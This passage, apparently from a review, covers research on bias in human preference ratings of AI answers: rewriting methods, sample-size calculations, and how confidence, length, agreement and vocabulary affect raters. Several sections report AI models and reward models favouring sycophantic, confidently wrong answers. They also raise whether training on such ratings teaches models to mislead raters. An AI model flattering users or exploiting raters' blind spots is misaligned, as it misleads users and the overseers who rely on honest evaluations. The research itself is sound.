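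A loose definition of "same meaning" can miss many changes in content. Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *PersonaFactory*, rewrote users' messages to chatbots in the voices of invented people. An AI judge rated 96.6% of the rewritten conversations as keeping the user's intent. Under stricter labels (same request, added content, dropped content or changed scope), only about three in four messages kept the exact request. The stricter labels suit a test of raters better, because an added fact gives raters a legitimate reason to prefer one version.

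Doan and colleagues also replaced numbers, quotations, web addresses and code with placeholders before rewriting, restored them afterwards, and retried any rewrite that had lost a placeholder. This is an easy way to protect a number such as a boiling point, but not a qualification such as "at sea level". Someone who knows the subject should therefore list the claims in each version and compare the lists, without knowing which version the test expects raters to prefer. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) measures changes in meaning, vocabulary, grammar and emotional tone, and these would make a good checklist.

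Readers who take no part in the main test should confirm that the formal version sounds more formal but not more confident. The check for confidence can follow *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), in which 129 participants saw two texts making the same scientific claim and marked on a five-point scale which one expressed it more confidently. They were not told that one text was by a person and the other by a language model.

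It also helps to have more than one writer or model produce the versions. In one of the systems that Priest tested, the choice of rewriting model accounted for 47% of the variation between versions of the same complaint, while the intended differences, such as age and education, accounted for 1.6%. With a single rewriter, a programme could easily mistake that model's habits for the effect of formal English.

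### Rewriting twice

Changing one feature of a text tends to change others, even when every fact survives. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told three models to answer in a particular style, and an AI judge compared these answers with ones written without a style instruction. When the instruction was to be concise, the judge found the styled answer more expert in only 25.6% of comparisons. If a programme made its answers plainer by shortening them and raters preferred the formal versions, the raters might be responding to register, length or apparent expertise.

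*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy, which is to rewrite the text twice and compare the two rewrites. If a plain answer contains a typo, a language model asked to make it formal will probably correct the typo as well. Comparing the original with the rewrite would then mix the effects of register and correction. The experimenter therefore asks the model to turn the formal version back into plain English and compares this second rewrite with the formal one, since neither contains the typo.

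Let R(y) be the score that a reward model gives to an answer y. Let F(y) and P(y) be what a language model produces when told to make y formal or plain and change nothing else. The effect of formality for one answer is then

d = R(F(y)) − R(P(F(y))) if the original is plain

d = R(F(P(y))) − R(P(y)) if the original is formal

and the average of d over all answers estimates how much formality adds to the score.

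To see why the accidental changes cancel, suppose that the score is a sum of two parts. One part, A, depends on the register and the content that rewriting leaves alone, and the other, B, depends on everything the rewriter alters by accident. Then

d = A(formal) − A(plain) + B(accidents in the formal text) − B(accidents in the plain text)

If the rewriter makes the same kinds of accidental change equally often in both directions, the two B terms are equal on average and cancel out. They may still differ in any single pair, so the method needs many answers.

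Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using a feature that should not matter: whether a review began with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and −5.6 again after a second rewrite restored the opening vowel. Someone comparing only the original with the first rewrite would blame the vowel for the two-point difference, which the typing errors had caused. Across the whole set, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero however many errors the researchers added, while the estimate from single rewriting became steadily less accurate. In several leading reward models, they then found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of longer and shorter answers had suggested.

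These experiments involved reward models, but the researchers note that the method extends to preferences between two answers. Human raters would see the two rewritten texts side by side, and the log-odds of their choices would replace the difference in scores.

The cancellation fails if the accidental changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. For instance, making a text formal might add words, while making it plain might remove qualifications. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), an AI judge gave simple rewrites an average of 9.38 out of 10 when they added a feature and 7.97 when they removed one, which suggests that direction can matter. Cancellation also fails if the two parts of the score interact, for example if raters penalize a typo more heavily in a formal answer than in a casual one.

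Even when the errors cancel, a second rewrite can't restore a fact that the first one lost. The comparison may then be fair, but it uses a poorer answer than the original. Some texts have too little of the feature to change. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o make a neutral question about folding clothes more positive and then negative, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". A programme that rewrites twice should therefore check the meaning and compare the lengths of the two versions that raters will see.

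### Showing the pairs to raters

Some raters may favour whichever answer is on the left, so a random half of them should see each pair in the opposite order. The analysis can then estimate the effect of position separately, as *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) does for votes by AI judges.

Hiding the test's purpose is harder when raters choose between two answers, because a rater who sees the same answer in plain and formal English side by side can easily guess the purpose. The programme can make this less likely by mixing a few test pairs into ordinary work and showing each rater only one pair per question. It could instead show each rater one version and ask how accurate it is. This is closer to the original technique and hides the purpose better, but it differs from the raters' usual task. Either way, the programme should tell raters in advance that their work includes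 some research, and explain the research afterwards.

Attention checks should have a correct choice that does not depend on taste, such as a pair in which one answer is about the wrong mountain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* admitted only people who had agreed with the majority on at least four of five practice examples. That was reasonable for judging which of two texts sounds more confident. In a test of preferences, the same rule would exclude raters with unusual tastes in style, whose choices are part of what the test should measure.

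Speed is also a poor reason to exclude a rater. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared pairs of short stories by different models. The fastest, an English student, took a median of 108 seconds per pair, while the slowest took 418. The researchers kept the fastest student after finding that excluding that student changed the overall results by no more than 1.9 points. A programme's staff should write its exclusion rules before they see any of the raters' choices.

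### Analysing the choices

For each choice, the basic model is

log-odds(rater picks the left answer) = p + c × (difference in correctness) + s × (difference in style)

Here p is the effect of being on the left, c is the effect of correctness and s is the effect of style. Each difference is 1 if only the left answer has the feature, −1 if only the right one does, and 0 if both or neither do. The exchange rate is s divided by c.

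Style may influence some raters much more than others, and its influence may also depend on the question. A mixed-effects model allows for this by letting c and s vary around an average between raters and between questions. Without it, the analysis would treat forty choices by one person as if forty people had made them, and would overstate how certain the result is.

In the story comparison, seven readers preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's in 60% of 140 choices. If the choices were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 68%, which would suggest a real preference. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* allowed for differences between readers and between story pairs, and reports an interval from 43% to 78%. That is consistent with no preference, or even a mild preference for GPT-4o.

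### How many ratings the test needs

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard formula for the number of independent choices needed to detect a preference:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / 4δ²

δ is the distance of the true preference from 50%, so it is 0.05 for a preference of 55%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance that the test detects the preference if it exists. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. The formula then reduces to about 1.96/δ² at 80% power and 2.63/δ² at 90%.

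| True preference | Ratings for 80% power | Ratings for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52.4% | about 3,400 | about 4,600 |
| 55% | about 785 | about 1,050 |
| 60% | about 200 | about 260 |

The 52.4% in the first row comes from an experiment on word choice described later. Halving a preference's distance from 50% quadruples the number of ratings needed to detect it, so a test with a few hundred ratings has little chance of detecting a preference that small.

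These figures are for pairs of equally correct answers. Showing that polish reduces the correct answer's share takes more ratings, because the programme has to estimate two percentages and compare them. Detecting the fall from 73% to 65% in the earlier example would take about 460 independent ratings for each of the two kinds of pair. A programme with a fixed budget can instead calculate the smallest preference it could expect to detect, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests for tests of models. With 1,000 independent ratings of equally correct pairs and 80% power, that is about 54.4%.

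Ratings are seldom independent, however. If each rater judges m pairs, the number of ratings needed grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same rater. With 40 pairs per rater and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.78, so the test needs about 1,400 ratings instead of 785. Giving many raters the same question has a similar effect, because the question's peculiarities influence all their choices.

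Lee found almost no such inflation from shared prompts in data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models' answers. Its users rarely submit the same prompt as each other, whereas a matched test deliberately repeats each question. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behaviour across items increased the budget needed for a significant result. On a set of toxicity ratings, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20.

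Collecting more ratings from the same raters can't fully make up for having too few raters. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proves a version of this for reward models, where some error remains with a fixed group of raters however many examples each one judges. The same reasoning applies to a test of raters. If seven people each judge a thousand pairs, the results still reflect only those seven people's tastes. A programme with money for more ratings should spend it on new raters and new questions before collecting more ratings from its current raters.

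Simulation gives a better estimate of how large the test must be than any single formula. The researcher assumes values for the effect of style and for how much raters and questions vary, generates artificial results from those values, and analyses them in the same way as the real results. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) did this 200 times for each combination of settings and counted how often the analysis detected the effect.

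A pilot can supply some of those values, but it estimates the size of a small preference poorly. Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 choices and works through an example in which 56% of 50 choices favour one model, which implies that the full study needs 731 choices. But the 95% interval around that 56% runs from about 42% to 70%, so the true requirement could be under a hundred or many thousands. It makes more sense to decide in advance how large a preference would matter to the programme, and to use the pilot to check whether raters notice the errors.

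That decision also helps the programme interpret a result of "no effect". An interval that lies wholly within, say, two points of 50% shows that any bias is too small for the programme to worry about, whereas failing to find a bias is not evidence that none exists. Priest used tests of this kind to show that the effects of style on decisions about money were below one percentage point, but chose that limit after seeing the main results and so presents it only as a benchmark. A rating programme should set its limit before it sees any results.

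### When the result misleads

If an error is too obvious, the test can make raters look less susceptible to style than they are. Suppose 98% choose the right answer when both answers are equally polished. Giving the wrong answer the same 0.4 advantage for polish as before lowers that to 97%, compared with a drop from 73% to 65% when the error was harder to see. The raters favor polish as much as before, but it rarely changes their choice. If nobody can detect the error, 60% choose the polished wrong answer and the exchange rate is meaningless. A test should include errors of varied difficulty and report results for easy and hard ones separately.

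Raters who guess the purpose of the test may also distort the result. Some will avoid the formal answer to prove that it hasn't swayed them, while others may choose it because they think the researchers expect them to. Researchers can ask raters at the end what they thought the test was about, and compare those who guessed with those who didn't. That comparison isn't conclusive, since people who notice the pattern may be more careful readers. Researchers can also check whether preferences changed as raters saw more test pairs.

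Dialect is especially hard to rewrite. A language model's version of Scots may sound like a caricature to a Scots speaker, and a rater who rejects it may be objecting to the imitation rather than the dialect. This problem may also affect the machine-translated dialect pairs discussed in a later section. Priest acknowledges that the 36 styles in the complaints study are "stylised representations of how groups write", and that real complaints might produce effects of a different size. It is better to have a native speaker write the dialect version and ask other speakers, who don't know its source, whether it sounds natural.

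A programme can also repeat the test with authentic texts that differ in meaning. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) used both matched and unmatched texts to test language models for prejudice against speakers of African American English. Unmatched texts are closer to how people write but give less control over content. If raters score the dialect lower in both tests, clumsy rewriting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

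## Do raters take confidence for correctness?

Suppose a model gives the boiling point of water on the summit of Everest as 85 °C, about 15 degrees too high. It could write "It boils at 85 °C", "It definitely boils at 85 °C" or "It may boil at around 85 °C". Raters might favour the firmer versions because they mark down the hedge for expressing doubt, because they like "definitely" for its own sake, or because a firm tone makes them less likely to notice that the number is wrong.

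Researchers have looked for all three effects since 2023, mostly with models that are now obsolete. Those models' error rates are out of date, but people's responses to tone have probably changed less.

### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is the most detailed study of what raters miss. It begins by measuring how much ten types of error lower an overall score: harmful content, faulty grammar or spelling, claims to abilities a chatbot lacks, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresentation of the request, and self-contradiction.

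Four models from 2023 wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, and the researchers added texts written by people. One group of crowd workers checked each of the 900 texts against a list of errors. A second group, who never saw the list, scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Using separate groups mattered because seeing the list changed people's scores. The error-checkers also gave overall scores, and these correlated more strongly than the second group's with almost every type of error.

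A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Four types had no measurable effect, but they were too rare for the experiment to show whether raters mind them.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) re-analysed PRISM, a public dataset of ratings from late 2023, in which 1,396 participants rated the importance of "factual and informative" answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average. The low weight on factual errors in Hosking and colleagues' regression may therefore mean that raters missed the errors, not that they didn't mind them. The weight may also be biased towards zero, because the regression counts an answer as correct if the crowd workers missed its error. The workers agreed less about factual errors (an agreement score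 of 0.64) than about refusals (0.94).

To catch inattentive workers, Hosking and colleagues included some pairs in which one text answered a different prompt. Workers rated the mismatched text lower more than 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although both texts came from the same model. The instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Some workers may have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question", but that would not explain why they reported more self-contradictions. The researchers suspect a halo effect from a bad first impression.

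### The same requests answered boldly and timidly

Irrelevance caused the bad impression in those pairs. To test whether tone could have a similar effect, Hosking and colleagues gave models one of four hidden instructions: to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if they didn't know the topic; to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively"; to use simple words, as if writing for a child; or to use long words and technical terms, as if they were experts. Five models, now including Llama 2 13B Chat, produced 1,500 texts with these instructions or with none.

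Separate groups of crowd workers marked errors, gave overall scores, and rated how assertive and complex each text was. Because the instructions might change how many errors the models made, the researchers also labelled 300 examples themselves. The table shows how often the crowd and the researchers found two kinds of error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents request: crowd | Misrepresents request: researchers |
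|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

As the tone became firmer, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowd found fewer. Assuming every error the crowd marked was real, the crowd caught at most about 57% of the factual errors in the uncertain texts, 21% in the ordinary ones and 9% in the authoritative ones.

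The crowd also missed faults that raters can spot without outside knowledge, such as repetition. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the authoritative texts, while the crowd found it in only 1.2%. For the ordinary texts, the figures were 5.1% and 3.2%. Ignorance of the subject therefore can't fully explain what the crowd missed, but a halo effect could.

In this experiment, a confident tone did more to hide mistakes than complex language did. The crowd's rate of factual errors hardly differed between simple and complex texts.

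The workers had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. But the job paid 60 pence per pair, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a worker had to read the prompt and two texts and check each text for seven kinds of error.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall scores, at 0.68 compared with 0.53 for complexity. The correlation can't show whether assertiveness raised the scores or good answers simply came across as assertive. Workers were asked how "assertive and persuasive" a text was, which makes this harder to settle, because readers who find a text persuasive will usually think it good. Average scores under each instruction are more informative. The authoritative texts scored slightly higher than the ordinary ones, and the uncertain texts scored lowest, which suggests that sounding uncertain lowered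 scores more than sounding authoritative raised them.

### What else changed with the tone

Each instruction changed what the models wrote as well as how they wrote it, so these texts were not counterfactual pairs. When told to sound uncertain, the models refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%. Leaving out the refusals doesn't solve the problem, since the remaining answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model wrote that it didn't know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater may give that answer a low score because it lacks the requested recipe rather than because it sounds uncertain.

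Tone was also part of the task in some cases. A product description is supposed to be compelling, so raters had good reason to prefer an assertive one.

The comparison with expert labels has weaknesses too. The experts were the researchers, who knew what they were testing and could recognise an authoritative tone. They acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The percentages also come from small numbers, with 14 factual errors in 57 authoritative texts, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 6 in 48 uncertain ones. Differences of that size could arise by chance, so the study doesn't establish that an authoritative tone makes models less accurate.

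The gap between crowd and researchers is better supported. It was 22.3 percentage points for authoritative texts and 5.4 for uncertain ones. By a rough calculation that treats the texts as independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. The gap for ordinary texts was 16.1 points, too close to the authoritative figure to tell them apart. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that raters are more alert to errors in uncertain texts than in authoritative ones, but little evidence that an authoritative tone hides errors better than an ordinary one.

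### Words of doubt in chosen and rejected answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four existing preference datasets for weakeners such as "I'm not sure" and strengtheners such as "I'm certain". They treated texts with neither as plain statements. One dataset is labelled synthetic, so some of the choices may not have come from people.

Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strengtheners appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. If "9% more often" means 109 choices against 100, raters chose the plain text over the one with strengtheners only about 52% of the time.

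Raters may have had good reason to dislike hedged answers. Zhou and colleagues also asked nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to answer exam questions and say how certain they were. The models were right 53% of the time when they used a strengthener and 32% when they used a weakener. If hedged answers in the preference datasets were also less accurate, raters who rejected them were often choosing the better answer. The counts don't hold correctness constant, so they can't show whether raters would still penalize hedging when the answers were equally accurate.

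The same paper measured how an open reward model trained on these datasets scored the three kinds of wording. The table compares the model's average scores with how often people relied on the same kinds of wording in a separate experiment.

| Wording | People relied on it | Average reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 86.3% | 4.03 |
| Strengthener | 89.4% | 0.82 |
| Weakener | 9.5% | −1.86 |

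On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 3.2-point lead means that plain statements would beat strengtheners in 96% of comparisons, and strengtheners would beat weakeners in 94%. These preferences are far stronger than those the raters showed. But the reward model was scoring fragments such as "I think it's", with no answer after them, which raters don't normally compare. The scores are better evidence that the reward model scores weakeners lower than of how much lower it would score them in a full answer.

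The human figures come from a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. Twenty-five people saw a question and the opening words of an AI agent's answer, then decided whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up. They relied on the agent 16% of the time when its answer began "Maybe it's", 44% for "I think it's" and 96% for "I'm certain it's". These figures measure reliance rather than preference, and it was sensible to rely on confident wording because the participants had little else to go on. They relied on plain statements almost as often as on strengtheners such as "I'm certain it's", so an answer already sounds sure without any marker of confidence.

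### How both results can hold

Hosking and colleagues seem to show that raters favour confident answers, while Zhou and colleagues found no preference for words like "certainly". The results are compatible because an answer can be assertive without such words. For example, "Boil the berries for ten minutes" is assertive, but Zhou and colleagues would count it as plain, the kind of text that raters preferred. Words such as "definitely" were also typical of the less convincing witnesses in the courtroom experiments described earlier.

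The two studies also measured different judgments. Hosking and colleagues' best evidence on tone is about which errors raters marked, while Zhou and colleagues' figures are about which text raters chose. A rater can miss an error in a confident answer without liking the answer more for its confidence. Factual errors had little weight in overall scores, so missing a few more might change few choices.

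PRISM helps to separate the effect of expressing doubt from the effect of failing to answer. Its participants rated up to four models' answers to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues estimated how ratings varied with wording, controlling for length, formatting, the model and the answer's position. Ratings were 2.14 points lower for each standard deviation increase in refusals or disclaimers about being an AI. Cautious phrases made no measurable difference. So Hosking and colleagues' uncertain texts may have scored low more because they were unhelpful than because they hedged.

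That inference has limits. Chen and colleagues chose the cautious phrases to represent safety, so they are not quite the same as weakeners. About six in ten of the conversations were about values or controversial topics, where people may expect some caution. The analysis has no gold labels, so it can't show whether a caveat was warranted.

### What hedges and long explanations do to trust

Later experiments have repeated the trivia game rather than Hosking and colleagues' comparison of error labels. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese and tested them in that language and in English. Participants relied on answers with strengtheners 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more often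 in Japanese than in English. The same people therefore took hedges less seriously in Japanese, so a programme can't assume that a translated hedge will have the same effect on its raters.

Hedges can help people find errors, but only if the hedges are in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked with an AI system. Hedging only the system's wrong contributions cut acceptance of them from 59% to 34%, without significantly changing acceptance of correct ones. When the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct contributions, and hedging had no significant effect on acceptance. If raters mark down all hedges alike, their ratings do not reward a model for putting hedges in the right places.

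Misplaced confidence also does lasting harm to users' decisions. In another version of their trivia game, Zhou and colleagues showed the full answers, awarded points and told people after each round whether the answer was right. When the agent gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, participants relied on such answers 73% of the time. For the remaining 30 rounds its wording matched its accuracy, but these participants made the right decision 86% of the time, compared with 98% for people who had instead seen five hedged answers that were correct. A programme that asks raters about single answers can't measure this harm, because it builds up over many answers.

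An answer can also seem more reliable because it is longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o were correct. In their second experiment, the answers opened with wording that conveyed high, medium or low confidence, and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants' confidence in the answers fell when the wording was less certain and rose with the length of the explanation.

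The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants had a 54% chance of giving a higher estimate to a random correct answer than to a random wrong one when they saw long explanations, and a 57% chance when they saw none. Guessing would give 50%. The longer explanations made participants more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

The models' internal probabilities were a better guide, scoring 75% to 78% on the same measure. People who read the models' normal explanations scored only 59% or 60%, so the explanations did not convey information that the models had. People's judgments improved when the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when that probability was low.

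As in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, instructions about confidence also changed the content. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When told to say it was unsure, it added that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible. Readers could have lost confidence because of the bad reasoning as well as the hedge.

The link between length and perceived accuracy also appears in ordinary ratings. Chen and colleagues report that PRISM participants saw longer answers as more "factual and informative", and that length was more strongly associated with overall ratings than any other feature measured. Longer answers may deserve some of this credit, since they can contain more information.

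### Convincing answers that agree with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters would choose a persuasive falsehood over a correct answer. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed convincingly. To make the false answer as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates and used the one a reward model scored highest.

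Five crowd workers compared each pair, without internet access or other fact-checking tools. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Workers who chose the false answer probably couldn't tell which explanation was true. The answer wasn't flattering them, because they were not the users who held the misconception.

"Harder" meant that Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, gave the misconception a higher probability of being true, so the evidence may be less clear in some of the hardest cases. The researchers call the dataset a proof of concept and recommend more thorough fact-checking for a definitive test. The false answers also combined agreement, detail and persuasive writing, so the result can't be attributed to confidence alone.

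The reward model used to train Claude 2 also scored some false answers above correct ones. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Across all misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. The higher figure may reflect a preference for detail as much as for agreement, since a correction without an explanation gives a reader much less information.

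Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human choices published by Anthropic. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views, and also more likely to choose truthful ones. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

But agreeing with a user is not a fault when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's dataset, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement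 was appropriate.

There were exceptions. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but slightly negative in Community Alignment. How much raters favour agreement therefore depends on who they are and what the programme asks them to do. AI evaluators can favour it more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), they preferred sycophantic answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

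### Missed errors, a penalty for doubt or a taste for certainty

The best-supported conclusion is that raters miss many factual errors and that hesitant wording makes them more alert. The evidence for this effect of tone comes mainly from one experiment on 2023 models, in which the content changed too. Steyvers and colleagues provide some support with their finding on length. They assigned explanations of different lengths to the same questions, and the longer ones made readers more confident but no more accurate.

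Expressing doubt also lowers an answer's rating, but the size of the penalty is uncertain. It was slight in the choices that Zhou and colleagues counted and much larger in the reward model's scores. Part of the penalty is for refusing to answer, and part may be fair because doubtful answers are more often wrong. The evidence is weakest for a preference for certainty, since raters slightly preferred plain statements to ones with strengtheners.

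None of this evidence shows how large the effect is for current models. The later studies by Rathi, Chen and Bhattacharjee did not check raters' error marks against gold labels, and today's models make fewer obvious mistakes. It is also unclear whether training on such ratings teaches models to mislead raters, which depends on what the reward model learns from the ratings.

A programme can separate the three effects among its own raters by running the test from the previous section with hedged, plain and strengthened versions of each answer. Pairing hedged with plain versions measures how much raters penalise hedging, and pairing plain with strengthened versions measures any preference for certainty. Showing raters wrong answers one at a time tests whether tone makes them miss mistakes.

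## Do raters reward formal vocabulary and polished prose?

Words such as "delve", "intricate" and "nuanced" became far more common in scientific abstracts in 2023 and 2024, after researchers began writing with ChatGPT. One explanation is that raters favoured answers containing these words, so training taught the models to use them. Juzek and Ward tested this explanation in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), and their experiment comes closest to a written matched-guise test of raters. They found a very small preference, which may not be a preference for formal language.

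### Finding the words and building the pairs

Juzek and Ward first compiled a list of words that human feedback might have promoted. They took 9,853 abstracts of biomedical papers from 2020, cut each in half, and had the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue from the first half. Only the tuned version's training had included people's preferences. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the tuned model's. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4. Some words made the list by chance, such as "radar", which was the subject of a few of the original abstracts.

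They then gave each word a score based on how much its rate had risen:

score = (tuned rate − base rate) / base rate × 100 / 1000

"Revolutionize", whose rate rose by 1,160%, scores 1.16, while "of", whose rate rose by 2%, scores close to zero. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores.

Juzek and Ward made the test pairs by having GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords and the tuned Llama write 500 new abstracts from each set. They discarded abstracts that were too long or too short, along with any containing "delve" or 20 other words already well known as signs of AI writing. They then took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring remaining abstracts for each set of keywords, and kept the 30 pairs with the widest score gaps. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones 1.7 points and 104 words.

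Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants from Global South countries where English is an official language or has many speakers, because developers often hire raters there. Nine in ten were from Africa. Each saw 20 of the pairs and said which version they preferred overall. The researchers excluded 187 people, nearly half: 158 failed attention checks, 18 answered too fast to have read the texts, and 11 completed too few pairs. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

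### How much a 52.4% preference matters

A preference of 52.4% is a lead of about 0.1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. In the matched test's worked example, 73% of raters chose the right answer over an equally polished wrong one. Giving the wrong answer a 0.1 advantage would lower that to about 71%. If raters couldn't see the error, the same advantage would give the wrong answer two or three more votes in every hundred.

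The preference itself is also less certain than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats every rating as independent. Their mixed-effects model drops that assumption and gives a very large test statistic of 33.2, but that statistic compares the 52.4% estimate with zero instead of 50%. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors from 50%, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 55%, so the data are consistent with no preference.

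The exclusions could have pushed the result either way. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, excluding careless readers removed the participants most likely to show the effect. But careless participants may also have clicked at random, in which case keeping them would have hidden a real preference among the others.

Both versions in every pair were academic prose by the same model, so the experiment also doesn't compare a formal register with a plain one. The result concerns particular words within academic English, some formal ("necessitate") and some not ("radar"). Llama wrote the two versions separately from a list of keywords, so they may also differ in sentence structure and in what they claim. Juzek and Ward checked the pairs for other patterns and found no clear ones, but they accept that some may remain. Neither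 version was right or wrong, so the choices can't show whether the words would outweigh an error.

Participants' response to "nuanced" counts against a general preference for these words. They chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this afterwards and treat it as a lead for further work. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 points to a text's score, more than the average gap between versions, so the pairs containing it had the widest gaps. The score therefore predicted the strongest preference in those pairs, but participants slightly preferred the lower-scoring version. How much a tuned model overuses a word is evidently a poor guide to how much raters like it.

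### When a word gives the machine away

An earlier, smaller experiment found a similar reaction to "delve". For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had ChatGPT write pairs of abstracts, one using at least three words from a list of 21 and the other using none. They recruited 201 people in India and, after exclusions, had 607 ratings of 30 pairs. Overall, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the listed words, but the difference was not statistically significant.

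In half the pairs, the version with listed words had "delve" in its first sentence. Participants preferred the other version in about 58% of those comparisons, a significant difference. In the other half, they chose the version with listed words about 52% of the time, too close to even to count as a preference. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had learned to associate "delve" with AI and were wary of it.

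The researchers also doubt their own method because participants may have been rejecting clumsy writing. Telling ChatGPT to use "surpasses" in an abstract about a study in which nothing surpassed anything else will make the abstract worse. For the later experiment, they therefore selected from texts that Llama had written without such instructions.

If the wariness is real, a preference for a word can reverse once people recognise it as a model's habit. The results of a vocabulary test would then apply only to the raters and period tested, and a programme would need to repeat the test with the words its current model overuses. Juzek and Ward checked samples of several varieties of English and found no evidence for a popular theory that "delve" came from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where it was supposedly more common in everyday English.

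### Programmers and wrong answers in 2023

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and found errors in 52% of its answers. Programmers still preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, and they overlooked the errors in wrong answers 39% of the time.

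The 52% describes GPT-3.5 in 2023 and is now only of historical interest. The other two figures come from a separate and much smaller part of the study, in which 12 programmers made 56 comparisons between answers to eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were wrong, compared with about 62% if they had chosen at random. With so few comparisons, the gap between those figures means little.

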